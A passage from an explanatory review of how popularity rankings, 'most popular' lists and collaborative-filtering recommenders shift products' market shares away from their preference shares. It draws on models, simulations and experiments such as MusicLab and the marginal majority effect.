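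The worse item can stay on top only because the ratio of attention between the two places (0.8/0.5) is larger than the ratio of quality between the two items (0.6/0.4). The more steeply attention drops from one place to the next, the better the lower item can be without overtaking the one above it. In the visibilities Maldonado and colleagues used, first place is only 1.11 times as visible as second. If users' attention followed those numbers, the top two items could stay in the wrong order only if their qualities were within about 11 percent of each other.

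### Why fewer items can attract more clicks

A popularity ranking can also favour a type of product because few products of that type exist. *The Few-get-richer* (Germano, Gómez and Le Mens, 2019) models items in two classes, such as left-leaning and right-leaning news sources. Some users prefer one class, some the other, and the rest are indifferent. The model divides each user's preference for a class equally among its items, so the class's preference share is the same whether it has three items or seventeen. Any effect of the number of items therefore comes from the ranking.

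The list shows items in order of their clicks so far. Moving up one place multiplies an item's weight in the user's choice by β, a number above 1. Suppose nearly all users are indifferent, so that each class has half of the total preference. An item in class 1 then has a preference weight of 1/(2M₁), where M₁ is the number of items in that class, and an item in class 0 has 1/(2M₀). If the class 1 item stands directly below the class 0 item, it has β times less visibility. It still gets more clicks, and eventually overtakes, if 1/M₁ is greater than β/M₀. Since M₀ = M − M₁, this means

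M₁ < M/(1 + β).

When this condition holds, all the items of the smaller class rise to the top. Germano and colleagues prove that the class then gets more than half of all clicks in the long run, if few enough users have a firm preference. If the class instead has more than βM/(1 + β) items, its items sink to the bottom and together get less than half of the clicks.

Germano and colleagues later estimated β = 1.22 from human choices. With that value and 20 items, the first condition covers classes of up to 9 items and the second covers classes of 11 or more. At the settled order, indifferent users give 83 percent of their clicks to a class of three items and 17 percent to a class of seventeen. Each class's preference share among these users is one half, so Δ is 1.65 for the class of three and 0.35 for the class of seventeen.

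In simulations with 100 users, the effect grew stronger as β rose and as more users were indifferent, because indifferent users are the ones whose clicks follow the ranking. The effect persisted even when users who preferred the larger class outnumbered those who preferred the smaller one seven to one.

The result depends mostly on the assumption that extra items divide a class's supporters without adding any. This is plausible for someone who wants a left-leaning account of a story and will read any of several, but less so for restaurants or novels, where a new item may win over people the others did not attract. The class's preference share would then rise with the number of items, which could offset its loss of rank.

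### Cats, dogs and 786 people

Germano and colleagues tested the prediction on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The 786 participants first stated whether they were a cat person, a dog person or neither. Each then chose one button from a vertical list of 20, saw the picture of a cat or dog behind it, and rated the picture. The cat pictures started at the top of the list and the dog pictures at the bottom, and only three or four buttons fitted on the screen without scrolling.

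The experiment had eight groups of about 100 people. The list contained 3, 8, 12 or 17 pictures of dogs. For each list length, one group saw a fixed order and another saw an order that changed with every click, with the most clicked picture on top.

Germano and colleagues also estimated the participants' preferences by fitting their model to all the clicks. Without any ranking effect, dog people would choose a dog 92 percent of the time and cat people 26 percent. These rates and the numbers of dog people, cat people and others in each group give a preference share for dogs, and so an estimate of Δ.

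| Dogs among the 20 pictures | Clicks on dogs, fixed order | Clicks on dogs, popularity order | Estimated s₀, popularity group | Δ, popularity order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| 12 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 1.08 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 1.07 |

The fixed lists show how strong position bias can be without feedback. Dogs had an estimated preference share of 63 to 71 percent in those groups but got only 27 to 44 percent of clicks, because they were listed at the bottom. Under the popularity order, they got more than half of clicks in every group. Three dogs together attracted 71 percent of clicks, while seventeen attracted 53 percent.

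Comparing the lists with 3 and 17 dogs supports the few-get-richer effect, but the evidence for a steady decline in between is weak. The group with 8 dogs happened to contain more dog people than the others, which explains much of its high figure. After correcting for this, Δ is about the same for 3, 8 and 12 dogs and differs only for 17. Each popularity list also ran only once, and a repeat with the same people could have ended differently.

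About 100 clicks are also too few for the order to settle, especially since the dogs started at the bottom. Under the fitted model, if the lists had run much longer, the dogs' share would have reached about 85 percent with three dogs and fallen to about 43 percent with seventeen. Given a preference share of 0.66, Δ would be 1.29 with three dogs and 0.66 with seventeen.

Removing products can help the ones that remain. Germano and colleagues warn that banning some websites known for false news could increase total traffic to such sites, because their readers would concentrate on fewer of them. Conversely, a platform that adds items of a neglected type to give it more exposure may reduce that type's total clicks.

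### A search engine with two answers

In *Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)*, Germano and Sobbrio (2018) find the same effect when the ranking is a continuous score instead of a numbered list. In their model, people search for the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether to vaccinate a child. Of the M websites, L give the minority answer and the rest give the majority answer. The chance that a person clicks a site is proportional to its score times that person's interest in it, and scores move gradually towards the click probabilities.

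In the simplest case, everyone knows which answer most sites give. People who lean towards the majority answer always click a majority site. A fraction f of people lean towards the minority answer. They put a weight a on reading something they agree with and 1 − a on reading what most sites report. Without a ranking, minority sites would get a share s₀ = af of all clicks. With one, setting their total score equal to their total share of clicks and solving gives

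s∞ = [af(M − L) − (1 − a)L] / (aM − L)

when L is below afM/(1 − a + af), and zero otherwise. For L = 1, this agrees with the formula that Germano and Sobbrio give for a single site carrying false news.

Suppose there are 20 sites, 45 percent of people lean towards the minority answer, and a is one half. The preference share of the minority sites is then 0.225, regardless of how many minority sites there are.

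| Minority sites | Long-run share of all clicks | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 1.86 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.48 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 |

A single site with the minority answer gets nearly twice the share that readers' preferences would give it. Seven sites with the same answer and the same potential readers end with no share, because each gets too few clicks to keep its score up, and the majority sites gradually take the readers who are willing to read either answer. The exact numbers assume that nobody mistakes the minority answer for the majority one. Germano and Sobbrio prove the general pattern without this assumption. They show that adding a site reduces the total share of all sites with its answer, unless the addition turns a minority into a majority or leaves the other answer with no sites.

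In the model, if scores affect clicks proportionally, two sites that give the same answer but start with different scores keep the same ratio of traffic, so an arbitrary head start lasts forever. Raising the score to a power works like the popularity exponent. The two sites even out if the power is below 1, and the gap keeps growing if it is above 1.

### The cut-off in a "most popular" list

Many news sites list only their N most read articles. *Analysis of Probabilistic News Recommender Systems* (Prawesh and Padmanabhan, 2012) gives the *New York Times*, the BBC and the *Wall Street Journal* as examples, and argues that such lists artificially inflate the counts of the articles they include and are easy to manipulate. The inflation comes from the cut-off. *News Recommender System* (2020), a review of the field, points out that the article in place N + 1 gets no exposure even if it is only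 negligibly less popular than the one above it.

Suppose 100 articles each have a preference share of 1 percent, and a ten-place list supplies a fifth of all reads, split evenly among its places. The other four fifths follow readers' preferences. A listed article then gets 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 percent of reads, and an unlisted one gets 0.8 percent. Their Δ values are 2.8 and 0.8, though readers like them equally. An article can make the list by a single read, and the extra reads it gets there then keep it on the list.

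Prawesh and Padmanabhan study the alternative of drawing articles at random, with probabilities proportional to their counts. A small difference in counts then makes only a small difference in exposure, and a few fake clicks can no longer push an article over a threshold. They find this method highly robust against common kinds of manipulation. Its drawback is that it sometimes recommends articles outside the current top N.

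Even this method is not exactly proportional, because an article can fill only one place in the list. If readers spread their clicks evenly over a ten-place list, an article with a preference share of 30 percent can get at most a tenth of the list's reads. Its overall share is then at most 0.8 × 30 + 2 = 26 percent, a Δ of 0.87. The same ceiling applies to a top-N list. A "most popular" list can therefore reduce the share of a very popular article while greatly increasing the shares of articles that only just qualify for the list.

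There are other methods besides these two. Prawesh and Padmanabhan (2021), in *A complex systems perspective of news recommender systems*, simulate a broader family of rules that includes the top-N list as a special case. With these rules, an editor can adjust how strongly the list amplifies small differences. News articles lose their readers within days, so their shares may never settle, and the boost an article gets in its first hours matters more than any long-run share.

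## What collaborative filtering does to shares in simulated markets

A "most popular" list recommends the same products to everyone, based only on market shares. A collaborative filter uses a table of how many times each customer has bought each product. Even a shop with 50 customers and 50 products has 2,500 of these counts. One purchase can change which customers count as similar, and so change what the filter shows several other people. A product's long-run share still has to satisfy an equation like the coffee shop's, but the response function would depend on all 2,500 numbers instead of one.

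Many filters also estimate tastes statistically, which makes them even harder to analyse. One common method, matrix factorisation, describes each user and each product by a few numbers, and predicts a rating by multiplying them in pairs and adding the results (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2024, *Artificial intelligence recommendations*). If a user's numbers are 0.9 and 0.2 and a song's are 4 and 1, the predicted rating is 0.9 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.8. The algorithm chooses the numbers that best reproduce the ratings it already has, which typically cover only 1 to 5 percent of user-product pairs. Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Algorithmic Recommendation and Competition*, say that it is difficult or impossible to work out mathematically how such estimates behave in small samples.

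Researchers therefore simulate the market. They set every buyer's preferences themselves, so they can run the market without a recommender and then with one, and compare each product's share.

### Fifty buyers on a map of tastes

After solving the two-product case with urns, Fleder and Hosanagar simulated a market with 50 buyers and 50 products. Each buyer and each product is a random point on a two-dimensional map, with most points near the centre. The closer a product is to a buyer, the better it suits that buyer's taste.

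Buyers choose by a logit rule, a standard formula in economics that turns the appeal of each option into a probability. Here the chance of buying a product is proportional to 1/d¹⁰, where d is its distance from the buyer, so a product that is 10 percent closer than another is 2.9 times as likely to sell. Buyers can also buy nothing, which counts as a product at a distance of 0.75 from every buyer.

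Buyers can choose only products they know. At the start, a buyer knows a product with probability

0.75 e^(−d₀²/0.35) + 0.25 e^(−d²/0.117),

where d₀ is the product's distance from the centre of the map. The first term makes mainstream products widely known, and the second adds a few products close to the buyer's own taste. The average buyer knows about six of the fifty.

A recommendation makes the buyer aware of the product from then on. It also makes the product more salient for that one purchase, which multiplies its weight in the choice by e⁵, or about 148. This raises the chance of buying a known product from 1 percent to 60 percent, but if the chance was only 0.01 percent, it rises to just 1.5 percent. Buyers therefore mostly follow recommendations that are fairly close to their taste, so reliance varies with the product, whereas in the coffee shop it was a fixed fraction α.

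The standard filter in the simulation finds the customers whose purchases are most similar to the buyer's and recommends the product that this group has bought most. Fleder and Hosanagar ran each market for 50 rounds without recommendations and 50 rounds with them, and repeated this on 1,000 random maps.

### Which products gained

The standard filter raised the average Gini coefficient of sales from 0.72 to 0.81. For ten of the markets, Fleder and Hosanagar also plotted each product's share before the filter against its share afterwards. Most products with small shares lost share, and most with large shares gained it. A few medium sellers became hits.

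This plot comes close to showing Δ for every product, since a point's height divided by its horizontal position is the ratio of the two shares. It shows the pattern but doesn't list the ratios, and some of the scatter is due to chance. The starting shares also reflect which products buyers happened to know about, so they match preference shares only if lack of awareness counts as part of preference.

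The Gini coefficient does set a minimum for the distortion. It rises fastest when purchases move from the smallest product to the largest, and moving 1 percent of all purchases in this way raises it by slightly less than 0.02. A rise of 0.09 therefore requires at least 4.5 percent of purchases to move from one product to another. In terms of Δ,

Σ s₀|Δ − 1| ≥ |change in Gini coefficient|,

provided that every product has a positive preference share and the market without the recommender reflects preferences alone. The left side is the average distance of Δ from 1, weighted by preference share. For the standard filter it is at least 0.09. The true figure could be much higher, because products that swap places do not change the Gini coefficient at all.

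Buyers might not notice the concentration, because with the standard filter the average buyer knew more products (6.3 instead of 6.0) while buying fewer different ones (1.5 instead of 1.7). Much of the increase in concentration came from salience, the tendency of a recommendation to make a product more tempting. When recommendations only informed buyers, the Gini coefficient rose by just 1.4 percent.

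### Discounting popularity

Shops often avoid recommending products that a customer would find anyway. Fleder and Hosanagar modelled this with a second filter, which divides the number of times similar customers have bought a product by its sales in the whole market. Suppose similar customers have bought product A 30 times and product B 8 times, and the market as a whole has bought A 600 times and B 80 times. The standard filter recommends A, but the second filter recommends B because 8/80 = 0.10 is higher than 30/600 = 0.05.

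With this filter the Gini coefficient rose only to 0.74, and it fell in 16 percent of the markets. The average buyer knew 6.8 products and bought 1.8 different ones, both more than before, but total sales still became slightly more concentrated because many buyers discovered the same products. Discounting does not help a product that no similar customer has bought, however well it might suit the buyer, because the numerator of its score is zero.

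Fleder and Hosanagar then compared eight rules, with 30 runs for each.

| What the recommender shows | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.72 |
| The product with the lowest sales | 0.45 |
| The product with median sales | 0.61 |
| Similar customers' favourite, discounted for total sales | 0.74 |
| The same, with popular products also discounted when finding similar customers | 0.74 |
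| Similar customers' favourite | 0.81 |
| The same, with popular products discounted only when finding similar customers | 0.81 |
| The best-selling product | 0.81 |
| The five best-selling products | 0.85 |

The effect of discounting popular products depends on where the discount is applied in the calculation. Applying it only in the search for similar customers left the result at 0.81, because buyers already had enough purchases on record for both methods to find much the same groups.

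Personalised recommendations did not reduce concentration compared with recommending the single best-seller to everyone. Many buyers ignored the best-seller because one product cannot suit every buyer's taste. The personalised filter recommended products popular among buyers with similar tastes, and buyers accepted these recommendations more often.

The effect of discounting also depends on how much variety buyers want. When Fleder and Hosanagar made buyers tire of products they had bought recently, the standard filter still raised the Gini coefficient, by 0.04 at the strongest setting, while the discounting filter lowered it by the same amount. Buyers who wanted a change rejected the familiar hits and accepted less popular suggestions, which only the discounting filter could offer.

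Other simulations also indicate that using sales data is a large part of the cause. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one that used film ratings from the website MovieLens. A filter based on similar users raised sales concentration, while a recommender based on the films' attributes lowered it. In another simulation, only a filter that penalised popularity increased sales diversity on a dataset of games.

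### A best-seller list as the baseline

All these comparisons start from a market with no recommendations, but many shops had best-seller lists before they had collaborative filters. Fleder and Hosanagar therefore repeated the comparison with a top-five list as the starting point. The Gini coefficient was 0.85 with the list, 0.82 with the standard filter and 0.75 with the discounting filter. So a filter can make sales more concentrated than they would be with no recommendations, but less concentrated than they would be with a best-seller list.

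Calvano and colleagues mention other possible baselines, including alphabetical order and lists chosen by people. Δ leaves less choice of baseline, because a product's preference share does not depend on what the shop used to display. Comparing a new recommender with an old one gives the ratio of their Δs, which can mislead a seller. Suppose a product's share is 10 percent based on preferences, 20 percent under a best-seller list and 16 percent under a filter. Its sales fall by a fifth when the shop replaces the list with the filter, but its Δ is still 1.6.

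### Training on data the recommender has shaped

Fleder and Hosanagar's results do not separate the effect of the feedback loop from the filter's other effects. A filter could concentrate sales because it estimates tastes badly, even if its recommendations never entered its training data.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt examined the feedback loop in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. They use "algorithmic confounding" to describe what happens when a platform treats choices influenced by its recommender as evidence of pure preference. They simulated 100 users and compared recommenders trained once, halfway through the simulation, with recommenders retrained after every round. Their benchmark was an ideal recommender that had access to every user's true preferences.

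When a recommender was trained only once, similar users' choices overlapped slightly more than under the ideal recommender, but the excess soon disappeared. With repeated training, it persisted and grew. Chaney and colleagues also found that repeated training amplified each recommender's effect on how consumption was distributed. Matrix factorisation, for example, made consumption more unequal than a recommender based on item attributes.

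They measured this inequality with the Gini coefficient and did not report the shares of individual items. A long-run share would have little meaning in their market because ten new items arrive in every round and nobody consumes the same item twice. After 100 rounds, no item can have more than 1 percent of total consumption.

Calzolari and colleagues report market shares for groups of products. Their simulated buyers know their own tastes but not the products, and without a recommender they search, at a cost, for a good match. The recommender applies matrix factorisation to a table of ratings that is about 1.2 percent full. Buyers follow its suggestion if it is good enough and otherwise start searching. Central products, which have mainstream characteristics, gained share in every version of the market, and peripheral products lost share.

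| How products differ | Central products, share with recommender ÷ share without | Peripheral products, same ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly in whom they suit | 1.21 | 0.79 |
| Equally in both ways | 2.41 | 0.84 |
| Mainly in quality | 1.72 | 0.62 |

Of all the simulation results, these ratios come closest to a table of Δ. They would equal Δ if searching took no effort and buyers always found their favourite. When searching takes effort, some buyers settle for a product they like less, so the baseline already differs from preference shares. The figure of 1.21 is also much less precise than the others.

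To isolate the loop, Calzolari and colleagues built the table of ratings in two ways. In one, users rated randomly chosen products. In the other, the recommender started with a few random ratings and collected the rest from users who followed its own suggestions. The results were similar, so the researchers conclude that the loop is secondary. Most of the concentration in their market comes from the algorithm's errors in estimating tastes from sparse data.

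The two recommenders learn from different kinds of data, which can explain the apparent contradiction with Chaney and colleagues. Calzolari's users report how much they liked a product, so a poor recommendation produces a low rating and corrects the estimate. In Chaney's simulation the recommender sees only choices, so a user who follows a poor recommendation appears to like the item. The feedback loop should therefore matter more on platforms that learn from purchases or plays than on those that learn from honest ratings.

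### Two years of retraining on Amazon purchases

More recent simulations start from real purchase records. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, used the Amazon histories of 2,191 people, with purchases grouped into 1,561 product categories. After six months of real data, they simulated two years of purchases, retraining the recommender every month on recent ones. On each simulated day, each person bought as many items as they really had that day, but the simulation determined which items. Each purchase came from a personal list of 20 recommendations with a probability equal to the adoption rate, which plays the role of α, and otherwise from a model of independent choice.

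The simulations covered six collaborative filters and a simple popularity list. For most of them, sales became more concentrated as adoption rose, while each person's purchases became more evenly spread. The largest increase in the market-wide Gini coefficient, 28 percent, came from LightGCN, which passes information along a network linking buyers to the products they have bought. NeuMF, which combines matrix factorisation with a neural network, was the exception. Its Gini coefficient rose at first but returned to about its starting level at full adoption. NeuMF also predicted real purchases most accurately, so an accurate algorithm did not have to concentrate sales at full adoption.

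Barlacchi and colleagues report Gini coefficients and curves of sales by rank, not each category's share against a preference benchmark. For LightGCN at full adoption, though, the curves are enough to estimate Δ for the categories outside the top 20. LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular categories, and sales in every other category stayed at their level before the simulation. More than 1,500 categories therefore had practically no share of the simulated purchases and a Δ of about 0, the minimum that the general limit allows when reliance is 1. If the top 20 had a combined preference share of 40 percent, for example, their average Δ would be 2.5.

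The NeuMF result is harder to interpret because the curve of sales by rank kept its shape, which could happen even if many categories changed places. If each category kept its rank, Δ would be near 1 for all of them. The distribution of buyers shifted towards popular categories. Sales of niche categories grew mainly because existing customers bought more, while medium and top sellers also attracted new customers.

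### Adoption rates and music streaming

In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi and colleagues extended this design to eight algorithms and a second market. They simulated 1,021 Amazon customers choosing among 1,448 items, and 366 users of the music service Last.fm choosing among 9,254 artists.

On Amazon, concentration generally rose with adoption. SpectralCF, another algorithm based on the network of buyers and products, produced the largest increase. Under it, the Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody always did. BPR and DCN-V2 also produced steep increases. ItemKNN, which recommends items that often appear in the same purchase histories, produced the smallest change and also increased sales of medium and niche products.

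By the inequality above, SpectralCF's increase of 0.24 means that at least 12 percent of all purchases went to different products. The run with zero adoption does not reflect preferences alone, because simulated shoppers who ignore the recommender still consider currently popular items, much as if they saw a best-seller list. If it did, the average distance of Δ from 1 would be at least 0.24. Since the baseline already includes this effect of popularity, the comparison may well understate the distortion.

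Accuracy tests that Barlacchi and colleagues ran before the simulation suggest why the algorithms differed. SpectralCF recommended only 1.7 percent of the Amazon catalogue, or about 25 items, to anyone. DCN-V2 recommended 4 percent and BPR 7 percent, while the other five covered between 39 and 71 percent. The three algorithms with the narrowest recommendations later concentrated sales the most. Much of the difference was therefore present before the loop started, which fits the conclusion of Calzolari and colleagues. But eight algorithms on one dataset are not enough to establish a rule.

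On Last.fm, the Gini coefficient changed much less as adoption rose, and for most algorithms it was highest at intermediate adoption rates. SpectralCF, which had recommended 57 percent of the artists in the initial test, barely changed the distribution of listeners across artists. The most popular music gained plays mainly from people who already listened to it. ItemKNN brought new listeners to niche music and produced the least concentrated market. The same algorithm can therefore have very different effects in a shop and on a music service.

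### What happened to coffee and electrical outlets

Barlacchi and colleagues report that under SpectralCF, when adoption rose from 0.2 to 0.8, purchases of coffee, the most popular item, rose by 36 percent, while purchases of electrical outlets fell by 86.4 percent. The total number of purchases is the same in both runs, so each product's market share changed by the same percentage as its purchases. If preferences were fixed, Δ at the higher adoption rate would be 1.36 times Δ at the lower rate for coffee, and 0.136 times for outlets.

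The figure for outlets suggests that the model's independent choices are not a fixed benchmark. If they were, a product would keep at least a fifth of its preference share at an adoption rate of 0.8, because a fifth of purchases would still follow taste. Outlets fell by 86.4 percent, which leaves 13.6 percent of their starting value, so they could stay above that floor only if their Δ at an adoption rate of 0.2 was at least 0.2/0.136, or 1.47. The recommender would have had to favour outlets strongly at the low rate and almost stop recommending them at the high one. More likely, shoppers who ignored the recommender also bought fewer outlets because outlets had become less popular.

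### Changes over the two years

Barlacchi and colleagues also followed each market month by month. On Amazon, when adoption was high, concentration rose faster at first and then slowed. The slowdown is consistent with shares approaching long-run values, but it does not show that they had reached them. The measure also counts all purchases made so far, so each new month affects it less than the last.

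At the end of the two years, each person's purchases were generally more evenly spread in the high-adoption markets than in the low-adoption ones, especially on Last.fm. Within every market, however, they became less even over time. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute this decline to the feedback loop, but it occurred at all adoption rates, including zero, so recommendations cannot be its only cause. When simulated shoppers choose independently, 40 percent of the items they consider are their own past favourites, which would narrow their purchases even without a recommender.

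## Experiments that run the same market with and without influence

In a simulation, researchers can set every buyer's preferences and rerun the market. With real people, the closest equivalent is to run several copies of one market at once and assign each visitor to a copy at random. In one copy, people choose without seeing what others chose, so each product's share estimates its preference share. In the others, people see what earlier visitors to the same copy chose. Random assignment makes tastes equal on average across the copies, so a product's Δ is its share in an influenced copy divided by its share in the independent copy.

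Running several influenced copies of the market is better than running one, because the spread between them shows how much early luck mattered. An average can hide that spread. In Fleder and Hosanagar's shop, coffee A's average Δ was 1.02 at a reliance of one half, but in any single market it was either 1.21 or 0.50.

Most of these experiments use no learning algorithm. They show people how many others chose each option, and sometimes sort the options by popularity. This still creates a feedback loop, because each choice changes what the next person sees.

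### MusicLab

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes MusicLab, a website where 14,341 people, most recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors picked a song from a menu of band names and titles, rated it while it played, and could then download it for free. A fifth of visitors saw only the band names and titles. The rest each went to one of eight "worlds", where the menu also showed how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero, and visitors did not know that other worlds existed.

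Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, first with a weak display of popularity and then with a strong one. The weak display was a grid in which each visitor saw the songs in a different random order. The strong display was a single column with the most downloaded song on top. In both experiments, the independent groups saw the songs in random order, so position could not favour any song on average. Listeners in these groups chose what to play from the names alone, so the shares used to measure preference include the appeal of a catchy title.

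*Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports how much the display changed what people played.

| | Grid in random order | Column sorted by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors | 7,149 | 7,192 |
| Chance of playing the current top song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance of playing a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |
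| Gini coefficient in the eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. In the experiment with the sorted column, the independent group's Gini coefficient was 0.19. By the same reasoning as for the simulated markets, a rise from 0.19 to 0.45 means that at least 13 percent of downloads went to different songs, and that Δ differed from 1 by at least 0.26 on average, weighted by preference share. In the most unequal world, the average difference was at least 0.37.

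Salganik and colleagues measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share between two worlds. Because some difference would arise by chance, they compared this average with the difference between random halves of the independent group. The worlds differed significantly more than the halves did under both displays. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible.

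The evidence that a stronger display makes market shares less predictable is weaker. Salganik and Watts report that unpredictability was about 50 percent higher with the sorted column than with the grid, with a p-value of about 0.06. Visitors were also not randomly assigned to the two displays, which ran one after the other and drew different groups of people. Women made up 36 percent of visitors in the grid experiment and 74 percent in the sorted-column experiment.

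A third experiment repeated the sorted column with 2,930 people who were older and more international. Inequality in the influenced worlds was similar, but different songs won. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier worlds but came fifth and sixth in the two new ones. Preference shares from one group of buyers therefore can't serve as the baseline for another. Unpredictability also seemed to fall. Salganik and Watts suspect this was because these visitors played twice as many songs, so good songs were less likely to go unheard.

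### One song in eight worlds

*Data from Success and Failure in Cultural Markets* (Salganik, 2008) provides the download counts needed to calculate Δ for each song. Its documentation prints the first line of the file as an example, so nobody picked the song for its results. The song is "This Upcoming Winter" by the band Ember Sky. In the independent group of the grid experiment, it had 44 of 1,578 downloads, a preference share of 2.8 percent.

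| World | Times played | Downloads | Downloads per play | Approximate Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 15 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 48 | 10 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 60 | 18 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 124 | 40 | 0.32 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 64 | 14 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 74 | 25 | 0.34 | 1.08 |
| 7 | 92 | 37 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| 8 | 84 | 28 | 0.33 | 1.21 |

The values of Δ are approximate because they are based on the assumption that each world had an eighth of the 6,625 downloads in the influenced worlds. Pooling the worlds avoids that assumption and gives the song 187 of the 6,625 downloads, again 2.8 percent, and a Δ of 1.01. So popularity counts hardly changed this song's average share, but in one world they more than halved it and in another they raised it by nearly three quarters.

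Part of this spread is due to chance. If visitors had ignored the counts, the song would have had about 23 downloads per world, with a standard deviation of 5, and most values of Δ would have been within about 0.2 of 1. The actual standard deviation of Δ is 0.48. The preference share is also uncertain, because it is based on 44 downloads and has a standard error of about 15 percent. An error in it would raise or lower all eight values of Δ by the same proportion.

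The table also suggests that influence affected how often visitors played a song, but not whether they downloaded it after playing it. By chance alone, nearly all the worlds would have had between about 58 and 93 plays, but the actual numbers range from 48 to 124. The fraction of plays that led to a download varies no more than chance would explain with so few plays. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) found the same pattern in the whole experiment: other people's choices affected which songs visitors sampled, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. In the trial-offer model of Maldonado and colleagues, popularity likewise affects which products people try, and quality determines whether a trial leads to a sale.

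None of these figures is a long-run share. A world in the grid experiment had about 830 downloads across 48 songs, or about 17 per song. In the supplement to their paper, Salganik and colleagues show that inequality and unpredictability had roughly levelled off by the end, and argue that more visitors would not have changed them much. But a Gini coefficient can stay steady while songs are still changing rank.

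Downloads were free, but the median visitor played one song and downloaded none, so a minority of visitors determined the market shares. Salganik and colleagues expect influence to be much stronger in real markets, which have marketing, critics and many more products. But influence could be weaker for familiar products, because people who have bought the same coffee for years have less reason to check how popular each option is than people who know none of the songs.

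### An upside-down chart

In MusicLab, songs became popular partly by luck, but the download counts were true. A fourth experiment, with 9,996 people, tested whether false popularity could sustain itself. One world opened with the true download counts from earlier visitors. Two others opened with the counts inverted, so that the most downloaded song swapped counts with the least downloaded, the second most with the second least, and so on. "It Does What Its Told", for example, started with 31 downloads instead of 10. New downloads were then added to the false counts, and the column was sorted by the total.

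Salganik and Watts report in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008) that for most songs the false popularity became real, while the very best songs regained popularity. The inversion also reduced demand, with visitors to the inverted worlds downloading an average of 1.1 songs, compared with 1.4 in the world with true counts. According to Salganik's data, they played fewer songs (about 6.3 instead of 7.2) and downloaded a smaller fraction of those they played (about 17 percent instead of 20).

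The experiment was probably too short to tell whether this result reflects lock-in for ordinary songs and self-correction for excellent ones. Worlds in the preceding experiment had ended with about 1,000 downloads each. If the inverted worlds started with about that many, their 2,200 or so new downloads only tripled the total. In the trial-offer model with a popularity exponent of 0.5, every false lead eventually disappears, but tripling the total removes slightly less than half of it. Many songs would therefore still have been in the wrong place when the experiment ended, even though none was locked in.

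### Lock-in or self-correction

With only two options, it is easier to see whether an early lead lasts. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (Van de Rijt, 2019) describes how the better option can overtake a worse one that led early. Many people choose whatever is most popular, but a substantial number choose what they think is best. Their choices make the better option look more popular, which encourages others to choose it, until it takes the lead.

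Van de Rijt tested this with seven questions, most of them about taste, such as which of two pieces of art people preferred. Participants saw how many earlier participants had chosen each option. In one run of each question, the less attractive option started with a false lead of about 110 to 10, and 3,500 people then chose. That option lost its majority on every question. The invented choices made up only about 3 percent of the record by the end, so this was a much longer test than the inverted music chart.

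Earlier work had also found self-correction. In laboratory experiments, people readily left an established platform when offered a better one, and incorrect majorities tended to reverse even where the theory of information cascades predicts that a group will get stuck on a wrong answer. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment on a website similar to Reddit, in which researchers gave randomly chosen new comments one false upvote or downvote. A false upvote made further upvotes more likely, but users offset a false downvote with extra upvotes. A market may therefore correct an unfair handicap more readily than an unfair advantage.

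Other experiments found lock-in. Macy and colleagues asked Democrats and Republicans in the United States whether they agreed with 20 statements on social issues, in eight separate worlds. Participants learned which party's supporters had agreed more so far in their own world, but not by how much. On 19 of the 20 statements, the party that was less inclined to agree when nobody saw others' answers ended up agreeing more than the other party in at least one world. Frey and van de Rijt asked 30 trivia questions in many parallel groups and found lock-in on only some of the questions.

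### The jump at one half

*The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the experiments by van de Rijt, by Macy and colleagues, and by Frey and van de Rijt, and explained most of the disagreement between them with two numbers. The first, d, is the difference between the two options' chances of being chosen when they are equally popular. The second, M, is the marginal majority effect, the amount by which an option's chance of being chosen jumps when its share goes from just below one half to just above it.

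In a tie, the less attractive option has a chance of (1 − d)/2. With the smallest possible lead, its chance is

(1 − d)/2 + M/2,

which is more than one half when M is greater than d. The option then tends to make more than half of the next sales, so it can keep its lead indefinitely. Without the jump, an option that people choose less often in a tie needs a substantial lead before popularity can make up for its disadvantage, and it may never get one.

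Gelastopoulos and colleagues also prove a minimum for the probability of lock-in when both options start level and M is greater than d:

2(M − d)(1 − d) / [(1 − d)(1 − d + M) + 2M].

In the earlier example of a coffee with a preference share of 0.40, a reliance of 0.2 and a screen that always shows the leader, M is 0.20 and d is 0.16. The formula gives at least a 5 percent chance that this coffee stays ahead for good, and the random-walk calculation for that rule gives the exact chance, 9.5 percent. If the coffee stays ahead, it ends with 52 percent of the market and a Δ of 1.3. Lock-in can occur with only a narrow majority, rather than a monopoly, because the jump occurs at one half and further popularity adds little.

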